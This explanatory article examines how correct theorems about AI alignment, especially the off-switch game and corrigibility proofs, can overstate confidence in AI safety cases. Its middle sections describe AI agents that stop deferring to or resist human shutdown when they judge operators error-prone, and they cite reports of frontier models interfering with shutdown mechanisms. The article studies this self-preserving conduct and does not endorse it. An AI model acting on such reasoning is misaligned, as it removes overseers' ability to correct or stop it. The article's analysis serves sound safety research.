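# Formal alignment results lending unearned credibility to AI safety cases

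## What is a safety case, and how does a theorem enter one?

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. Operators of nuclear plants, railways and military equipment in the UK have written them for decades, and since 2024 researchers and government bodies have been working out what one would look like for the most capable AI systems. Some of the evidence they have in mind consists of theorems stating that an AI system, or a way of training one, has some desirable property if certain assumptions hold. Such a theorem can be correct and still make a safety case look stronger than it is. This happens when a developer cites the proof, or a regulator accepts it, as strong grounds for confidence that a real system has the property, although nobody has shown that the assumptions hold for that system.

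### Claims, arguments and evidence

The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), which regulates nuclear sites in Great Britain, expects a safety case to lay out a trail from claims through arguments to evidence. In the current guide for its inspectors, ONR's *Safety cases*, a claim is an assertion that the operator can show to be true with appropriate confidence. An argument is the reasoning that connects the claim to its support, and evidence is the body of facts underneath: calculations, test results, operating experience and so on. The guide's sample claim concerns reactor fuel. With an argument and some evidence added for illustration, the trail might run:

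- Claim: the fuel stays intact, and so keeps its radioactive products in, during normal operation and foreseeable faults.
- Argument: fuel of this design fails only above a certain temperature, and no foreseeable fault heats it that far.
- Evidence: furnace tests on sample fuel rods, and calculations of the peak temperature in each fault.

Real safety cases have many layers of claims. ONR's *The Purpose, Scope, and Content of Safety Cases* (2022) gives an example of a top-level claim that it is safe to restart a reactor with its graphite in its current condition and run it for a set number of years. "It is safe" and "current condition" are too vague to test, so the writers break the claim into narrower ones until each can rest on something a specialist can check. ONR considers evidence worthless if it isn't properly linked to a claim.

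A safety case also needs an objective and a scope, which *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett et al., 2024) lists alongside arguments and evidence. The objective defines "safe enough". In the paper's example, the developer must show that the system's yearly probability of causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths is below one in ten million. The scope sets out the conditions under which the argument holds, including its assumptions. The paper's hypothetical case allows for about a year of improvement from better prompting and surrounding software. If the system improves more than that, the developer must write a new case. A safety case starts from the presumption that the system is unsafe, so an unsupported assumption counts against the developer.

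### From reactors to frontier AI

Safety cases began in the British nuclear industry. After the fire at the Windscale reactor in 1957, Parliament introduced licensing for nuclear installations, first in an Act of 1959 and then in the Nuclear Installations Act 1965. Most accounts date the safety case from the 1965 Act, which required a licence, and a standard condition of that licence required an adequate safety case (Wilkinson, 2002, *Safety Cases*). The offshore oil and gas industry adopted safety cases after the Piper Alpha disaster of 1988, which killed 167 men. The railways adopted them in 1994, around the time of privatisation, and defence from 1996. According to *Should healthcare providers do safety cases?* (Sujan, Habli and colleagues, 2016), civil aviation uses them only in part, since certifying an aircraft does not require one.

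Under the safety case approach, the regulator sets a goal and the operator must show that it has met that goal. Older rules told manufacturers which technical standards to follow. The change gives operators room to deal with new technology, and also lets them choose the evidence. An AI developer can therefore include a theorem if it thinks the theorem helps, and much then depends on whether the reviewer can judge it. Sujan and colleagues make the general point that this much freedom needs strong review.

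In 2024, Buhl and colleagues proposed safety cases for frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose systems), and the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) announced a research programme on them. AISI noted that Anthropic and Google DeepMind had already put something similar into their safety policies. It took its definition of a safety case from a Ministry of Defence standard, which requires a "compelling, comprehensible, and valid case". AISI expected the evidence for AI to include empirical, conceptual and mathematical arguments. However, most frontier developers were not using approaches based on asymptotic or formal proofs, and AISI thought it unclear whether those approaches could scale to frontier models.

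The safety engineers Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, complain that AI researchers write safety cases mainly to justify releasing a finished model, whereas other industries develop the case alongside the system, from early development to decommissioning. This is a practical problem for theorems about training, because their assumptions concern what happened while the model was learning, and a team that starts its safety case at release may no longer be able to check them.

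### What a theorem establishes

In early proposals for AI safety cases, a developer could argue that a model was too weak to do serious harm. That argument stops holding as models become more capable, and the developer then needs an argument about what the model will choose to do, which is the problem of alignment. An AI system is aligned if it acts on the goals that its developer and users intended. A misaligned system might act on other goals, such as gaining power or escaping human oversight, and still behave well in tests.

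Theorems are appealing in safety cases because tests cover only the situations that someone thought to try, and people may be unable to judge the work of a system more capable than themselves. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) produced the first detailed sketch of a safety case whose central evidence is theory about training, though they do not think it yet supports a strong argument.

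Every theorem has the form "if these assumptions hold, this follows". With assumptions A₁ to Aₙ and conclusion C:

(A₁ and A₂ and … and Aₙ) → C

The proof establishes that the conclusion follows from the assumptions. Because it does not establish that any of the assumptions are true, it does not establish the conclusion on its own.

Pythagoras's theorem is a familiar case. If a triangle is flat and has a right angle, the square of its longest side equals the sum of the squares of the other two. A triangle on the Earth's surface that runs from the North Pole down to the equator, a quarter of the way round, and back up to the pole also has a right angle, and each side is about 10,000 kilometres long. Someone who applied the theorem to two of the sides would expect the third to be about 14,100 kilometres. The theorem is still true, but they applied it to a triangle that isn't flat, and rechecking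 the proof would not reveal that mistake.

A toy theorem about alignment has the same structure. Suppose that:

1. for every question, some honest answer earns more reward in training than any dishonest answer; and
2. training produces a system that gives, to every question, an answer with the highest available reward.

Then the system answers every question honestly. The proof takes one line. A dishonest answer would earn less than some honest one, so it could not have the highest reward, which contradicts the second assumption. The proof is valid, but it does not show that any real system meets the two assumptions. That depends on human judges, reward signals and training runs. If either assumption turned out to be false, the system could still be honest, but the theorem would give no reason to think so.

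### Verified programs and trained systems

Formal verification is the better-established use of proof in safety work. An engineer describes a system mathematically, writes a mathematical specification of what it should do, and proves that the description meets the specification, usually with a computer checking each step. For a program that sorts lists, the specification would be that the output contains the same items as the input, in sorted order. The proof would cover every possible list, which testing could not do. But it would apply to the real program only if the compiler and processor behave as the mathematics describes them.

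A formal alignment result is a different sort of theorem from a proof that a program meets its specification. A trained model's behaviour comes from a very large collection of numbers adjusted by training, not from code that someone wrote line by line, and there is no agreed mathematical specification of "honest" to compare it with. So the theorem tends to be about the training process or the incentives it creates. The toy theorem above doesn't describe the system's inner workings. It derives what the system will do from what training rewards, by assuming that training ended up where the theory supposes and that the reward tracks the property people care about. Past success in verifying programs is therefore fairly weak grounds for trusting a theorem about incentives.

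### Where the theorem goes in the case

In a safety case, a theorem is evidence for one claim, and its assumptions become further claims that need their own evidence. *A Formal-Methods Approach to Provide Evidence in Automated-Driving Safety Cases* (2022) gives the example of a self-driving car with three components, which sense, plan and act. A machine-checked proof shows that if the components behave as their formal models describe, under the driving conditions the car is meant for, then the car keeps its safety guarantee. In the safety case, this proof is the sole evidence that the formal model meets the guarantee. The developer needs other evidence that the actual sensors, planner and controls behave like their models. The example supposes that the formal model as a whole holds with a probability of at least 0.99, a figure about the components that the proof could not have supplied.

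The toy alignment theorem would go into a case in the same way. Say the system is an AI research assistant, and the top-level claim is that it does not knowingly report false results to its developer. Under that claim would come at least four others:

- Honesty follows from the two assumptions. The proof is the evidence.
- Honest answers earned the most reward in training. Evidence might come from experiments on how often the human judges who set the reward fall for false answers.
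- Training found the answers with the highest reward. Evidence might come from deliberate attempts to find better-rewarded answers that the system had missed.
- The assistant in use is still the system that the theorem describes, and it faces questions that the theorem covers. Evidence might come from monitoring and from records of later changes.

The proof fully establishes the first of these but doesn't support the rest. The theorem also requires honest answers to win on *every* question, but an experiment with judges can test only a sample.

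The step from assumptions to conclusion is deductive, while the steps from experiments to assumptions are inductive, meaning they make a claim probable without guaranteeing it. According to *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), a sound safety case needs valid deductive steps and inductive steps that each meet a threshold of probability or credibility fixed in advance. A perfect proof cannot make up for experimental evidence that falls below that threshold. *Modular Assurance of Complex Systems Using Contract-Based Design Principles* (2024) reaches much the same view from general assurance standards, holding that confidence in a conclusion depends on the inference and on each of the premises.

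None of this requires special rules for mathematics. ONR already expects nuclear operators to identify their key assumptions, the basis for each, and how sensitive the case is to them. *Assurance 2.0* (2020), a manifesto for reforming safety cases and similar arguments, recommends that engineers develop any theory separately from the case that uses it, so that others can review and validate the theory. It also recommends leaving an unsupported side claim visible in the argument as a reminder that the step is incomplete.

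### Unearned credibility

Unearned credibility is the confidence people place in a safety claim because of a theorem, beyond what the theorem and the evidence for its assumptions support. Suppose a regulator would give the claim about the research assistant a 60 per cent chance of being true on the test results alone, and 95 per cent after reading the proof. If the evidence for the assumptions justifies only 70 per cent, ten of the 35 added points are earned and the other 25 are unearned. In practice, nobody could measure this so precisely. The regulator would be overconfident even if the assistant were honest and never did any harm.

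Unearned credibility can build up even when everyone involved is sincere and the document lists every assumption in an appendix. This distinguishes it from fraud, in which a developer hides a failed test or misstates what a theorem assumes. It can also arise when the proof is correct. Mathematicians sometimes publish wrong proofs, which more careful checking catches, but no amount of checking would find an error in the toy theorem. Ordinary optimism is harder to separate out. People who want to release a product tend to think well of its safety with or without mathematics, and they may cite a theorem as little more than decoration. As a rough test, if their confidence would be the same without the theorem, the theorem was not its source.

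In frontier AI, unearned credibility from formal results is so far more a concern than a documented problem, and the clearest examples of misplaced trust in proofs come from other fields.

Theorems can deserve credit, sometimes a lot. A proof can cover cases that nobody could test one by one. It can also replace a vague worry, such as whether a system is honest, with narrower questions about rewards and training that people may be able to investigate. If there were good evidence for the toy theorem's assumptions, the regulator should be more confident in the research assistant than the tests alone would justify. How much more would depend on the strength of that evidence and on how closely the deployed assistant matched the system in the theorem.

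## How can a correct theorem support a wrong conclusion about safety?

A sound proof can stop supporting a safety claim at several points between the mathematics and the real system. The examples here are simplified, and more than one of these problems can affect the same safety case:

- An assumption is false. A proof that a model answers honestly might assume that human judges spot every false answer, when persuasive ones sometimes get past them.
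- Nobody can test an assumption. A proof might assume that a model behaves the same way whether or not anyone is watching, and any test of that involves watching.
- The formal property is not the one people care about. A model that truthfully answers every question it receives could still keep quiet about a danger nobody asked about.
- A good solution exists, but training may not find it. A proof that some setting of a model's parameters would make it honest does not show that training will arrive at that setting.
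- Readers take an average-case bound for a worst-case one. A model that errs once in a thousand questions overall could be wrong every time about one rare poison.
- Readers take a result about a limit for a bound on a system of actual size. A proof that errors vanish as training data grows without end is compatible with frequent errors after a trillion examples.
- Qualifiers drop out as the result passes from paper to summary to safety case to decision. "Honest if judges catch every false answer" could become "provably honest" in the summary, "honest" in the safety case and "safe" in the decision to release.

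### The off-switch game

A well-known theorem about AI safety concerns shutdown. A machine can't achieve its goal once it is off, so it may have a reason to stop people from switching it off, whatever the goal is. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) looked for a design that removes this reason.

In their model, a robot considering a single action has three options. It can act without consulting the human, switch itself off, or defer, which means telling the human what it proposes and waiting for the human to let it go ahead or switch it off. The action is worth U to the human, which can be positive or negative, and a robot that is off produces 0. The human knows U. The robot has only a probability distribution over U, and its sole aim is to do as well as possible for the human. A rational human in this model lets the robot go ahead if U is at least 0 and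 switches it off otherwise.

The theorem concerns the robot's incentive to defer, Δ, which is the expected value of deferring minus the expected value of the better alternative. If the human is rational, then:

Δ = min( E[U | U > 0] · P(U > 0), E[−U | U < 0] · P(U < 0) ) ≥ 0

The left-hand term is what the robot gains by deferring instead of switching itself off, and the right-hand term is what it gains by deferring instead of acting at once. Neither can be negative, so deferring is never worse than either alternative. If the robot gives some probability to both the action being good and the action being bad, Δ is above zero and deferring is the single best choice, because a rational human's veto removes only bad outcomes.

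Suppose the robot thinks the action is worth +10 with probability 0.9 and −10 with probability 0.1.

| Robot's choice | If the action is good (0.9) | If the action is bad (0.1) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | +10 | −10 | 8 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Defer to a perfectly rational human | +10 | 0 | 9 |
| Defer to a human who errs with probability e | 10(1 − e) | −10e | 9 − 10e |

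Deferring to a rational human is worth one point more than acting, because the human blocks the one case in ten where the robot would have done harm. The last row covers a human who sometimes blocks a good action or approves a bad one. If the human errs 5 per cent of the time, deferring is worth 8.5 and the robot still asks. At 10 per cent, deferring is worth 8, the same as acting, so the robot has no incentive to ask. At 20 per cent, it is worth 7, and a robot trying to do its best for the human acts without asking.

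More generally, if the good and bad outcomes are equally large and the robot assigns probability p (above one half) to the action being good, its incentive to defer disappears when the human's error rate e reaches 1 − p. The robot defers only while it thinks the human is less likely to be wrong than the robot itself. If it were 99 per cent sure of its proposal, a human error rate of 1 per cent would be enough to end deference. A robot that learns more about its user will often become more confident, so a guarantee in a safety case that held at launch could later fail. Both p and e are the robot's own estimates, so a robot that underrates its operator might override someone who never makes mistakes.

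Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged this trade-off. They gave the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, where it would be irresponsible to give the toddler an off switch. They also proved that a robot with no uncertainty about U should defer only if the human is perfectly rational. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, then derived a formula for any belief and any error rate. The last line of their proof gives 9 − 10e for the numbers above. The printed theorem has a wrong subscript, so anyone who copied it would get 8 instead of 9 for a perfectly rational human and conclude that the robot had no incentive to defer.

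### What a safety case could take from the theorem

Suppose a developer wants to cite this theorem for an AI assistant that manages a company's servers. The theorem would justify a sentence like this one:

> Suppose the assistant always chooses what it expects to be best for the operator. It is unsure whether a proposed change is good or bad, but it is certain that the operator will approve good changes and reject bad ones. If there is only one decision to make and asking has no downside, the assistant's best choice is to ask.

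It would not justify this:

> The assistant will not resist shutdown, because we have designed it to be uncertain about what its operator wants.

The claim about shutdown omits the theorem's assumptions that the operator is rational, that there is only one decision and that asking carries no penalty. It also applies a result about the best choice for an idealised agent to the behaviour of a trained system. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, points out that nothing in the transformer architecture of current language models obviously corresponds to a rule such as maximising expected utility. The property differs too, because in the game acting without asking is the same move as disabling the off switch, whereas a real assistant could skip the question and still stop when told to.

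A developer could defend the intermediate claim that the assistant has an incentive to ask about changes of this kind as long as it expects the operator to be wrong less than one time in ten. This claim follows from the calculation with errors, and it is more useful than the original theorem because someone could measure how often operators are wrong.

According to *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026), recent evaluations found that some frontier models interfered with a shutdown mechanism while trying to finish a task. This finding doesn't contradict the theorem, but it suggests that a developer should test for shutdown resistance directly, whatever theorem the safety case includes.

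### Relaxing the assumptions

Later work has changed the assumptions of the game one or two at a time, and deference often turns out to depend on them.

In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), the framework behind the off-switch game, a robot learns a person's goals by working with them. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) considers what happens if the robot's designers make a mistake. In its example, the robot's reward function has a 10 per cent chance of containing a sign error. In half of those cases, an action that loses the human 50 points looks to the robot like a large gain. The robot doesn't know that its reward function could be faulty, so no instruction from the human, including a shutdown command, changes its choice. This happens in 5 per cent of runs, so the average loss over all runs is 2.5 points. The other runs can't make up for it, because no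 run can earn more than 2 points. Carey concluded that unless designers get the robot's beliefs and learning rules right for every circumstance that matters, the theorems are "no substitute for a working shutdown button".

Neth's objection applies even when the designers make no such mistake. For example, an assistant might be deciding whether to book its user an expensive hotel, which it estimates is equally likely to be worth anything from −10 to 90 to her. Booking straight away is worth 40 on average, while asking her first and following her answer is worth 40.5 if the answer is reliable. But she might mishear, say what she thinks she ought to want, or lie. If the chance of a misleading answer is more than about 1.2 per cent, the assistant does better to book straight away than to follow her answer. At an error rate of 2 per cent, it would still be willing to hear her answer, but would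 book the hotel whatever she said.

The theorem also assumes that the robot maximises expected utility and is certain that it will update its beliefs by Bayes' rule. Neth argues that real systems may meet neither condition, and that agents that give extra weight to the worst outcomes can have good reason to avoid information.

The off-switch game was attractive because designers would not need to specify people's preferences correctly, since the robot would always check with a person. If people's answers can mislead the robot, whether it checks depends on its initial beliefs about what people want, and those beliefs may be just as hard to specify.

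*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) considers humans who choose well most of the time but confuse options of similar value. The robot defers to such a human only if it is uncertain about her preferences, and even then it may not. In 1,000 simulated games, a robot that kept only its best estimate of the human's preferences never deferred.

Always deferring to a human may not be the best policy, even if the human is perfectly rational and wants the same thing as the assistant, because each may know something the other doesn't. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a user who wants to delete some files. The user knows whether the computer runs an old or a new operating system, and the assistant knows whether its code suits the old or the new one. The four combinations are equally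 likely. Running the code is worth +3 if both are old, +5 if both are new, −1 for old code on the new system, and −5 for new code on the old system, which crashes. If the assistant always asks, the user should say yes only on the new system, and the average payoff is (5 − 1)/4 = 1. If the assistant runs old code without asking and asks only about new code, the average rises to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75.

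Garber and colleagues also found that an obvious remedy, giving the human more information, sometimes makes the AI defer less. If the AI can tell the human everything it has observed, there is a best joint strategy in which it always defers. But when communication is limited, allowing one extra message can take the AI from always deferring to almost never deferring. Someone who knew only the result for full communication might reasonably but wrongly expect every increase in communication to help.

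Freedman and Gleave's post *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* (2022) examines two further assumptions, that the game lasts one round and that giving feedback doesn't lower the human's payoff. Over several rounds, a robot that has been switched off loses the chance to learn and act later. In the post's worked example, the robot gains one point by asking the human, so it has no incentive to ask if the interruption lowers the human's payoff by more than one point. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had already noted that the human's decision is the robot's only source of information in their model. With other sources, the robot might disable the switch, learn what it needs to know and then decide.

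### Building deference in

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) describes an agent designed to be corrigible, meaning that it lets people correct it or shut it down. The agent has five separate goals: deferring to the human, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and doing its task. The goals are weighted so that the first four override the task in any conflict. In a one-round game, the agent defers no matter how often the human errs, because its reward for deferring outweighs everything else.

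Nayebi proves that an agent can meet the one-round conditions for corrigibility and still leave the human worse off on average. To rule this out, he again assumes a competent human, in this case an overseer who switches the agent off whenever stopping has the higher expected value.

Another theorem covers agents that act over many rounds and have learned their goals imperfectly. The abstract describes the learning error as a mean-squared error, which is an average, but the theorem assumes a limit on the largest error across all possible histories. A system with a tiny average error could still have a large error when someone tries to switch it off, and the theorem would not cover that system.

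The theorem also restricts the discount factor γ, the weight the agent gives to reward in the next round relative to this one. It requires each of three safety margins to exceed 2Mγ/(1 − γ), where M is larger than the sum of the four safety weights. One of those margins is smaller than the smallest safety weight, so M is more than four times that margin. So γ/(1 − γ) must be below 1/8, which means γ must be below 1/9. Reinforcement learning usually uses values above 0.9. Even when the condition holds, the bound on the chance of failure over ten rounds multiplies the learning error by more than 400 million. As stated, the theorem offers very little assurance about an agent that plans ahead.

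### How the conditions get lost

The abstract of *The Off-Switch Game* concludes that an appropriate level of uncertainty about objectives leads to safer designs. This is broader than the theorem, though the paper states the conditions clearly. The abstract of *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond) opens by stating that uncertainty about human preferences "naturally incentivizes" agents to defer, and doesn't mention there that the human has to choose well. *The Oversight Game* (2025) says Nayebi's framework "provably satisfies corrigibility criteria", without giving the conditions on weights and errors.

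These are passing summaries for specialists, and there is no sign that anyone has approved a system because of them. But someone writing a safety case could easily start from an abstract or a related-work section. A summary can include the condition in one sentence. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018), for example, notes that the agent may ignore a shutdown command if the human is likely to choose badly.

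### Why imperfect theorems can still help

Most applied mathematics relies on assumptions that aren't exactly true, and engineers use it all the time. The standard formula for how far a steel beam bends, for example, assumes the steel is perfectly elastic, which it isn't. The formula is useful because engineers know roughly how far a real beam can depart from that ideal before the answer goes badly wrong.

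The same reasoning applies to the off-switch game. No human is perfectly rational, but in the worked example the robot keeps half of its original incentive to defer when the human errs 5 per cent of the time. A reviewer who rejected the theorem just because people make mistakes would be ignoring some evidence. The theorem also provides a counterexample to the general claim that any machine with a goal will resist shutdown. That seems a reason to be somewhat more confident in designs that resemble the machine in the theorem.

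The theory's larger benefit may be to help developers decide what to test. Without it, a developer might press the off switch many times and count how often the system complies. A developer who knew the work on the off-switch game would have reason to measure how often operators approve harmful actions or block good ones, how often the system expects these errors, and whether its confidence in its own proposals is justified. They would also have reason to check whether better-informed operators receive fewer questions, which few testers would otherwise think to do.

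Theorems about what goes wrong can be similarly useful. *The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) proves three theorems which suggest that agents meeting some innocuous-looking conditions will often try to prevent or cause a shutdown button being pressed, even when they must give something up to do so. An engineer can treat those conditions as a list of things to avoid building in.

Neth doubts that reassuring theorems will get much further. Interesting guarantees rest on strong assumptions that many real systems may not meet, and weakening the assumptions to cover more systems leaves little that can be proved. Neth allows that someone may find assumptions in between, but thinks we know too little about future AI agents to count on it. Neth also thinks it isn't enough for a system to defer nearly always, because one failure could do irreversible harm and there is no good evidence that failures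 would be rare.

This seems right as an objection to calling a system provably safe, but a safety case can aim lower, at acceptable risk in a particular use. For an assistant that books hotels, the theorem and measured error rates together might provide much of the support the case needs. For a system that could do irreversible damage, it would be better if shutdown did not depend on the system's incentives. Carey suggests looking for designs that obey a shutdown command as long as one small, verified module works correctly, even if the rest of the system contains errors. Such designs would leave far fewer assumptions to check, but they are not yet a solution, because Carey's own examples show that a robot with a hard-coded shutdown response can still do harm if it finds a way to avoid the situations in which the button works.

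## How much confidence can a proof add to a claim about a real system?

A safety theorem may put the chance of failure below, say, one in a million, but that bound applies only if the theorem's assumptions hold. A regulator who is unsure of the assumptions also has to allow for the chance that they are false. Elementary probability implies that when the bound is very small, nearly all the remaining risk usually comes from the chance that the theorem doesn't apply.

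### The chance that the argument is wrong

Suppose a report calculates that the chance of some catastrophe is one in a billion. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, argue that readers should not simply adopt this figure, because it is the chance of catastrophe if the report's argument is sound. Let X be the catastrophe and let A mean that the argument is sound. Either A is true when X happens or it is false, so the chances of these two cases add up to the chance of X:

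P(X) = P(X and A) + P(X and not A)

The chance that two things are both true is the chance of one multiplied by the chance of the other given the first. Writing "given" as a vertical bar:

P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|not A) P(not A)

The report gives only P(X|A), the probability of catastrophe X if its argument A is sound. The total risk also includes the chance that the argument is flawed and the catastrophe happens. In the paper's example, the report's figure is about one in a billion, and the argument looks very solid, with a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed. If it is flawed, the chance of catastrophe is also one in a thousand. This adds a risk of one in a million, which makes the total about a thousand times the report's figure. A proof that the catastrophe is impossible would reduce the one-in-a-billion risk to zero but leave the one-in-a-million risk unchanged.

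A one-in-a-thousand chance of a flaw may be optimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1 and 1 per cent of biomedical papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as papers in the top journals. The rate may well be lower in mathematics.

Doubt about an argument could in principle raise or lower the risk estimate it supports. When the estimate is one in a billion, doubt tends to raise it, because almost any alternative is higher. Doubt matters much less for ordinary risks, and would hardly change a reported risk of 10 per cent.

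Ord and colleagues divide soundness into three parts: the background theory is adequate (T), the model of the particular situation is adequate (M), and the calculation is correct (C). They treat C as independent of the other two, which gives:

P(A) = P(T) × P(M|T) × P(C)

"Adequate" means accurate enough for the purpose, as Newton's mechanics is for most engineering. The paper gives a historical example of each kind of failure. Lord Kelvin estimated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old, using a theory of heat that predated the discovery of radioactivity. The designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test in 1954 understood the physics, but their model left out a reaction involving lithium-7, and the explosion reached 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8. NASA lost a Mars probe in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones.

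For an alignment theorem, T would include the general account of how training shapes behaviour, M would be the description of this system and its users, and C would be the proof. Computer proof checkers, which verified several major mathematical results in 2026, can bring P(C) close to 1, but they have no effect on the other two factors.

In 1999, physicists put the risk that the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider in New York would convert the Earth into "strange matter", a hypothetical substance that might spread by transforming ordinary atoms, at below two in a billion per year. Their argument had around 30 steps. If each had a one-in-10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3 per cent, more than a million times the reported risk. When the collider had been running for five years, Tegmark and Bostrom noticed that the argument treated the Earth's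 survival so far as evidence of safety, even though observers will always find that their own planet has survived. They corrected for this and got an even lower risk, under one in a trillion per year. An unsound argument can have a true conclusion, so the probability of disaster if the argument is unsound, P(X|not A), is usually well below 1.

### A theorem with a one-in-a-million bound

Consider a hypothetical AI system that controls the valves in a chemical plant. A theorem shows that its chance of causing a serious accident in a year is at most one in a million, if certain assumptions hold. Reviewers think there is a 0.9 probability that they all hold. If any of them is false, the reviewers put the chance of an accident at 5 per cent. Taking the theorem's bound at its maximum:

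P(accident) = 0.000001 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.0050009

This is about 0.5 per cent, or one in 200, which is 5,000 times the theorem's bound. The developer could try to reduce it in several ways:

| Change | Chance of an accident in a year |
|---|---|
| No change | 0.5001% |
| Tighten the theorem's bound to one in a billion | 0.5000% |
| Raise the probability that the assumptions hold to 0.99 | 0.0501% |
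| Cut the chance of an accident when an assumption is false to 0.5% | 0.0501% |

Making the theorem a thousand times stronger barely reduces the risk. Better evidence about the assumptions cuts the risk tenfold if it supports them. A safeguard that doesn't depend on the theorem, such as a mechanical relief valve, could reduce the risk by as much.

The theorem still adds a fair amount of confidence here. If the reviewers would have put the chance of an accident at 5 per cent without it, it has justified a tenfold reduction. Someone who looked only at the bound would infer a 50,000-fold reduction, most of which would be unjustified.

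A probability of 0.9 may also be too generous. Suppose the theorem has five independent assumptions, each 95 per cent likely to be true. The chance that all five are true is 0.95⁵, or about 77 per cent, and the chance of an accident rises to about 1.1 per cent. To be 99 per cent sure of the whole set, the reviewers would need to be about 99.8 per cent sure of each assumption. Without independence, the chance that all five are true could be as high as 95 per cent, if they were always true or false together, or as low as 75 per cent, if no two could be false at once. Reviewers who check the assumptions one at a time, and feel fairly satisfied with each, could easily overestimate the chance that all of them are true.

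### The probability of perfection

Software engineers have had a similar problem for decades. A proof supports the absolute claim that a program is correct, but safety targets are usually probabilities. In commercial aviation, the target is around one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Rushby (2009), in *Software Verification and System Assurance*, explains that random testing can establish failure rates down to about one in 10,000, while testing for one in a billion could take 114,000 years. Developers of critical software therefore concentrate on showing that the software is correct, but it wasn't clear how to convert evidence of correctness into a failure rate.

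In 2000, Bev Littlewood proposed estimating the probability that a program is perfect, meaning that it will never fail in its stated use. Perfection is a stronger property than correctness, because a program can meet its specification and still fail if the specification was wrong. One way to interpret this probability is as the proportion of perfect programs among all those that comparable teams, using comparable methods, might have written for the same job.

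Rushby relates this to failure with the same formula that Ord and colleagues used:

P(fails) = P(fails|perfect) P(perfect) + P(fails|imperfect) P(imperfect)

A perfect program never fails, so the first term is zero. In the second term, the chance that an imperfect program fails on a given occasion can't be more than 1. Therefore:

P(fails) ≤ P(imperfect)

A reviewer who is 99.9 per cent sure that a program is perfect can claim that it will fail at most one time in a thousand. This estimate is very cautious, since many imperfect programs fail only rarely.

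The idea is most useful for a system that has a backup. Littlewood and Rushby (2009) developed it in *Reasoning about the Reliability of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* with the Sizewell B nuclear power station in mind. The reactor there can be shut down by either a complex software system or a much simpler hard-wired one. The chance of both failing together can't be found by multiplying their failure rates, because some emergencies are harder to handle than others, and an emergency that defeats one system is more likely to defeat the other. If each failed on one demand in a thousand, we therefore couldn't conclude that both would fail together only once in a million. Experiments have confirmed that separately written programs do not fail independently.

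Littlewood and Rushby avoid this problem by multiplying two different quantities. One is the chance that the main system fails on a given demand, p_A, and the other is the chance that the simple backup is imperfect, p_B. The argument goes as follows:

1. Both systems can fail together only if the main system fails and the backup is imperfect, because a perfect backup would have worked.
2. Assume the worst about an imperfect backup, which is that it fails every time the main system does.
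3. Whether the backup is perfect is a fixed fact about its design, which doesn't vary from one emergency to the next. If p_A and p_B are known, a failure of the main system today gives no further information about it.
4. So the chance that both fail is at most p_A × p_B.

If both numbers are one in a thousand, the result is one in a million. Hard emergencies don't invalidate the calculation, because the second step already accounts for them. The same reasoning applies to a simple monitor that watches a complex system and raises an alarm, although its false alarms can also cause trouble.

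In practice, reviewers have to estimate p_A and p_B, and one mistake could undermine both estimates. The engineers might have misunderstood what counts as an emergency, for example, and built both systems accordingly. Littlewood and Rushby add a term C for the chance of such a shared fault and assume that the pair always fails if there is one:

P(both fail) ≤ C + (1 − C) × p_A × p_B

They suggest that C might be about one in 100,000. If p_A and p_B are each one in a thousand, the total is about 1.1 in 100,000, or 11 times the product alone. Dividing both p_A and p_B by ten would reduce the total by only about 9 per cent.

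### Where a verified program can still fail

A valid proof that a program meets its specification doesn't make the program perfect. Rushby lists the main hazards:

- The requirements are wrong. This seems to be the leading source of failure in safety-critical systems. Rushby counts it against the safety case as a whole and leaves it out of his assessment of verification.
- The formalisation is wrong. The mathematical specification might contradict itself, in which case anything follows from it, though engineers have ways to rule this out. More often it is consistent but doesn't mean what its writers intended. When researchers ran mechanical checks on a number of specifications that people had written without such tools, they found flaws in most of them.
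- The formalisation is incomplete. A proof might cover an algorithm, for example, while a programmer translates the algorithm into code by hand.
- The theorem prover has a bug and accepts a false theorem.

Rushby ranks wrong formalisation first among the hazards of verification itself, incompleteness second, and errors in the prover a distant third. He knew of no case in which a false result from a major verification system was later used elsewhere. He observes that non-specialists tend to worry most about the prover.

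Rushby illustrates how a reviewer might use this ranking with figures based on judgement and experience. He supposes that the main system fails once in 10,000 demands and that the verified backup should have a similar chance of being imperfect. He would assign about a tenth of that chance, or one in 100,000, to the prover and divide the rest between wrong and incomplete formalisation.

Formalisation probably deserves an even larger share for an alignment theorem, because honesty is much harder to specify than the conditions for shutting down a reactor.

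### Could a large neural network be "possibly perfect"?

Littlewood and Rushby intended claims of perfection only for very simple systems. They would look for evidence such as a formal specification that accurately captures what the engineers need, a proof that the software implements it, and an absence of failures in testing. If even one failure occurs in the final tests, the claim is false and the engineers must replace the whole component. At Sizewell B, nobody thought it plausible to claim perfection for the main system, which had about 100,000 lines of code.

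A large language model does badly by these criteria. It may have hundreds of billions of parameters, it has no formal specification for most of what people want from it, and it makes mistakes in ordinary use. A reviewer would have to put its chance of being imperfect at or very near 1. The reviewer would then learn nothing from the inequality, because its upper bound on the chance of failure would be about 1.

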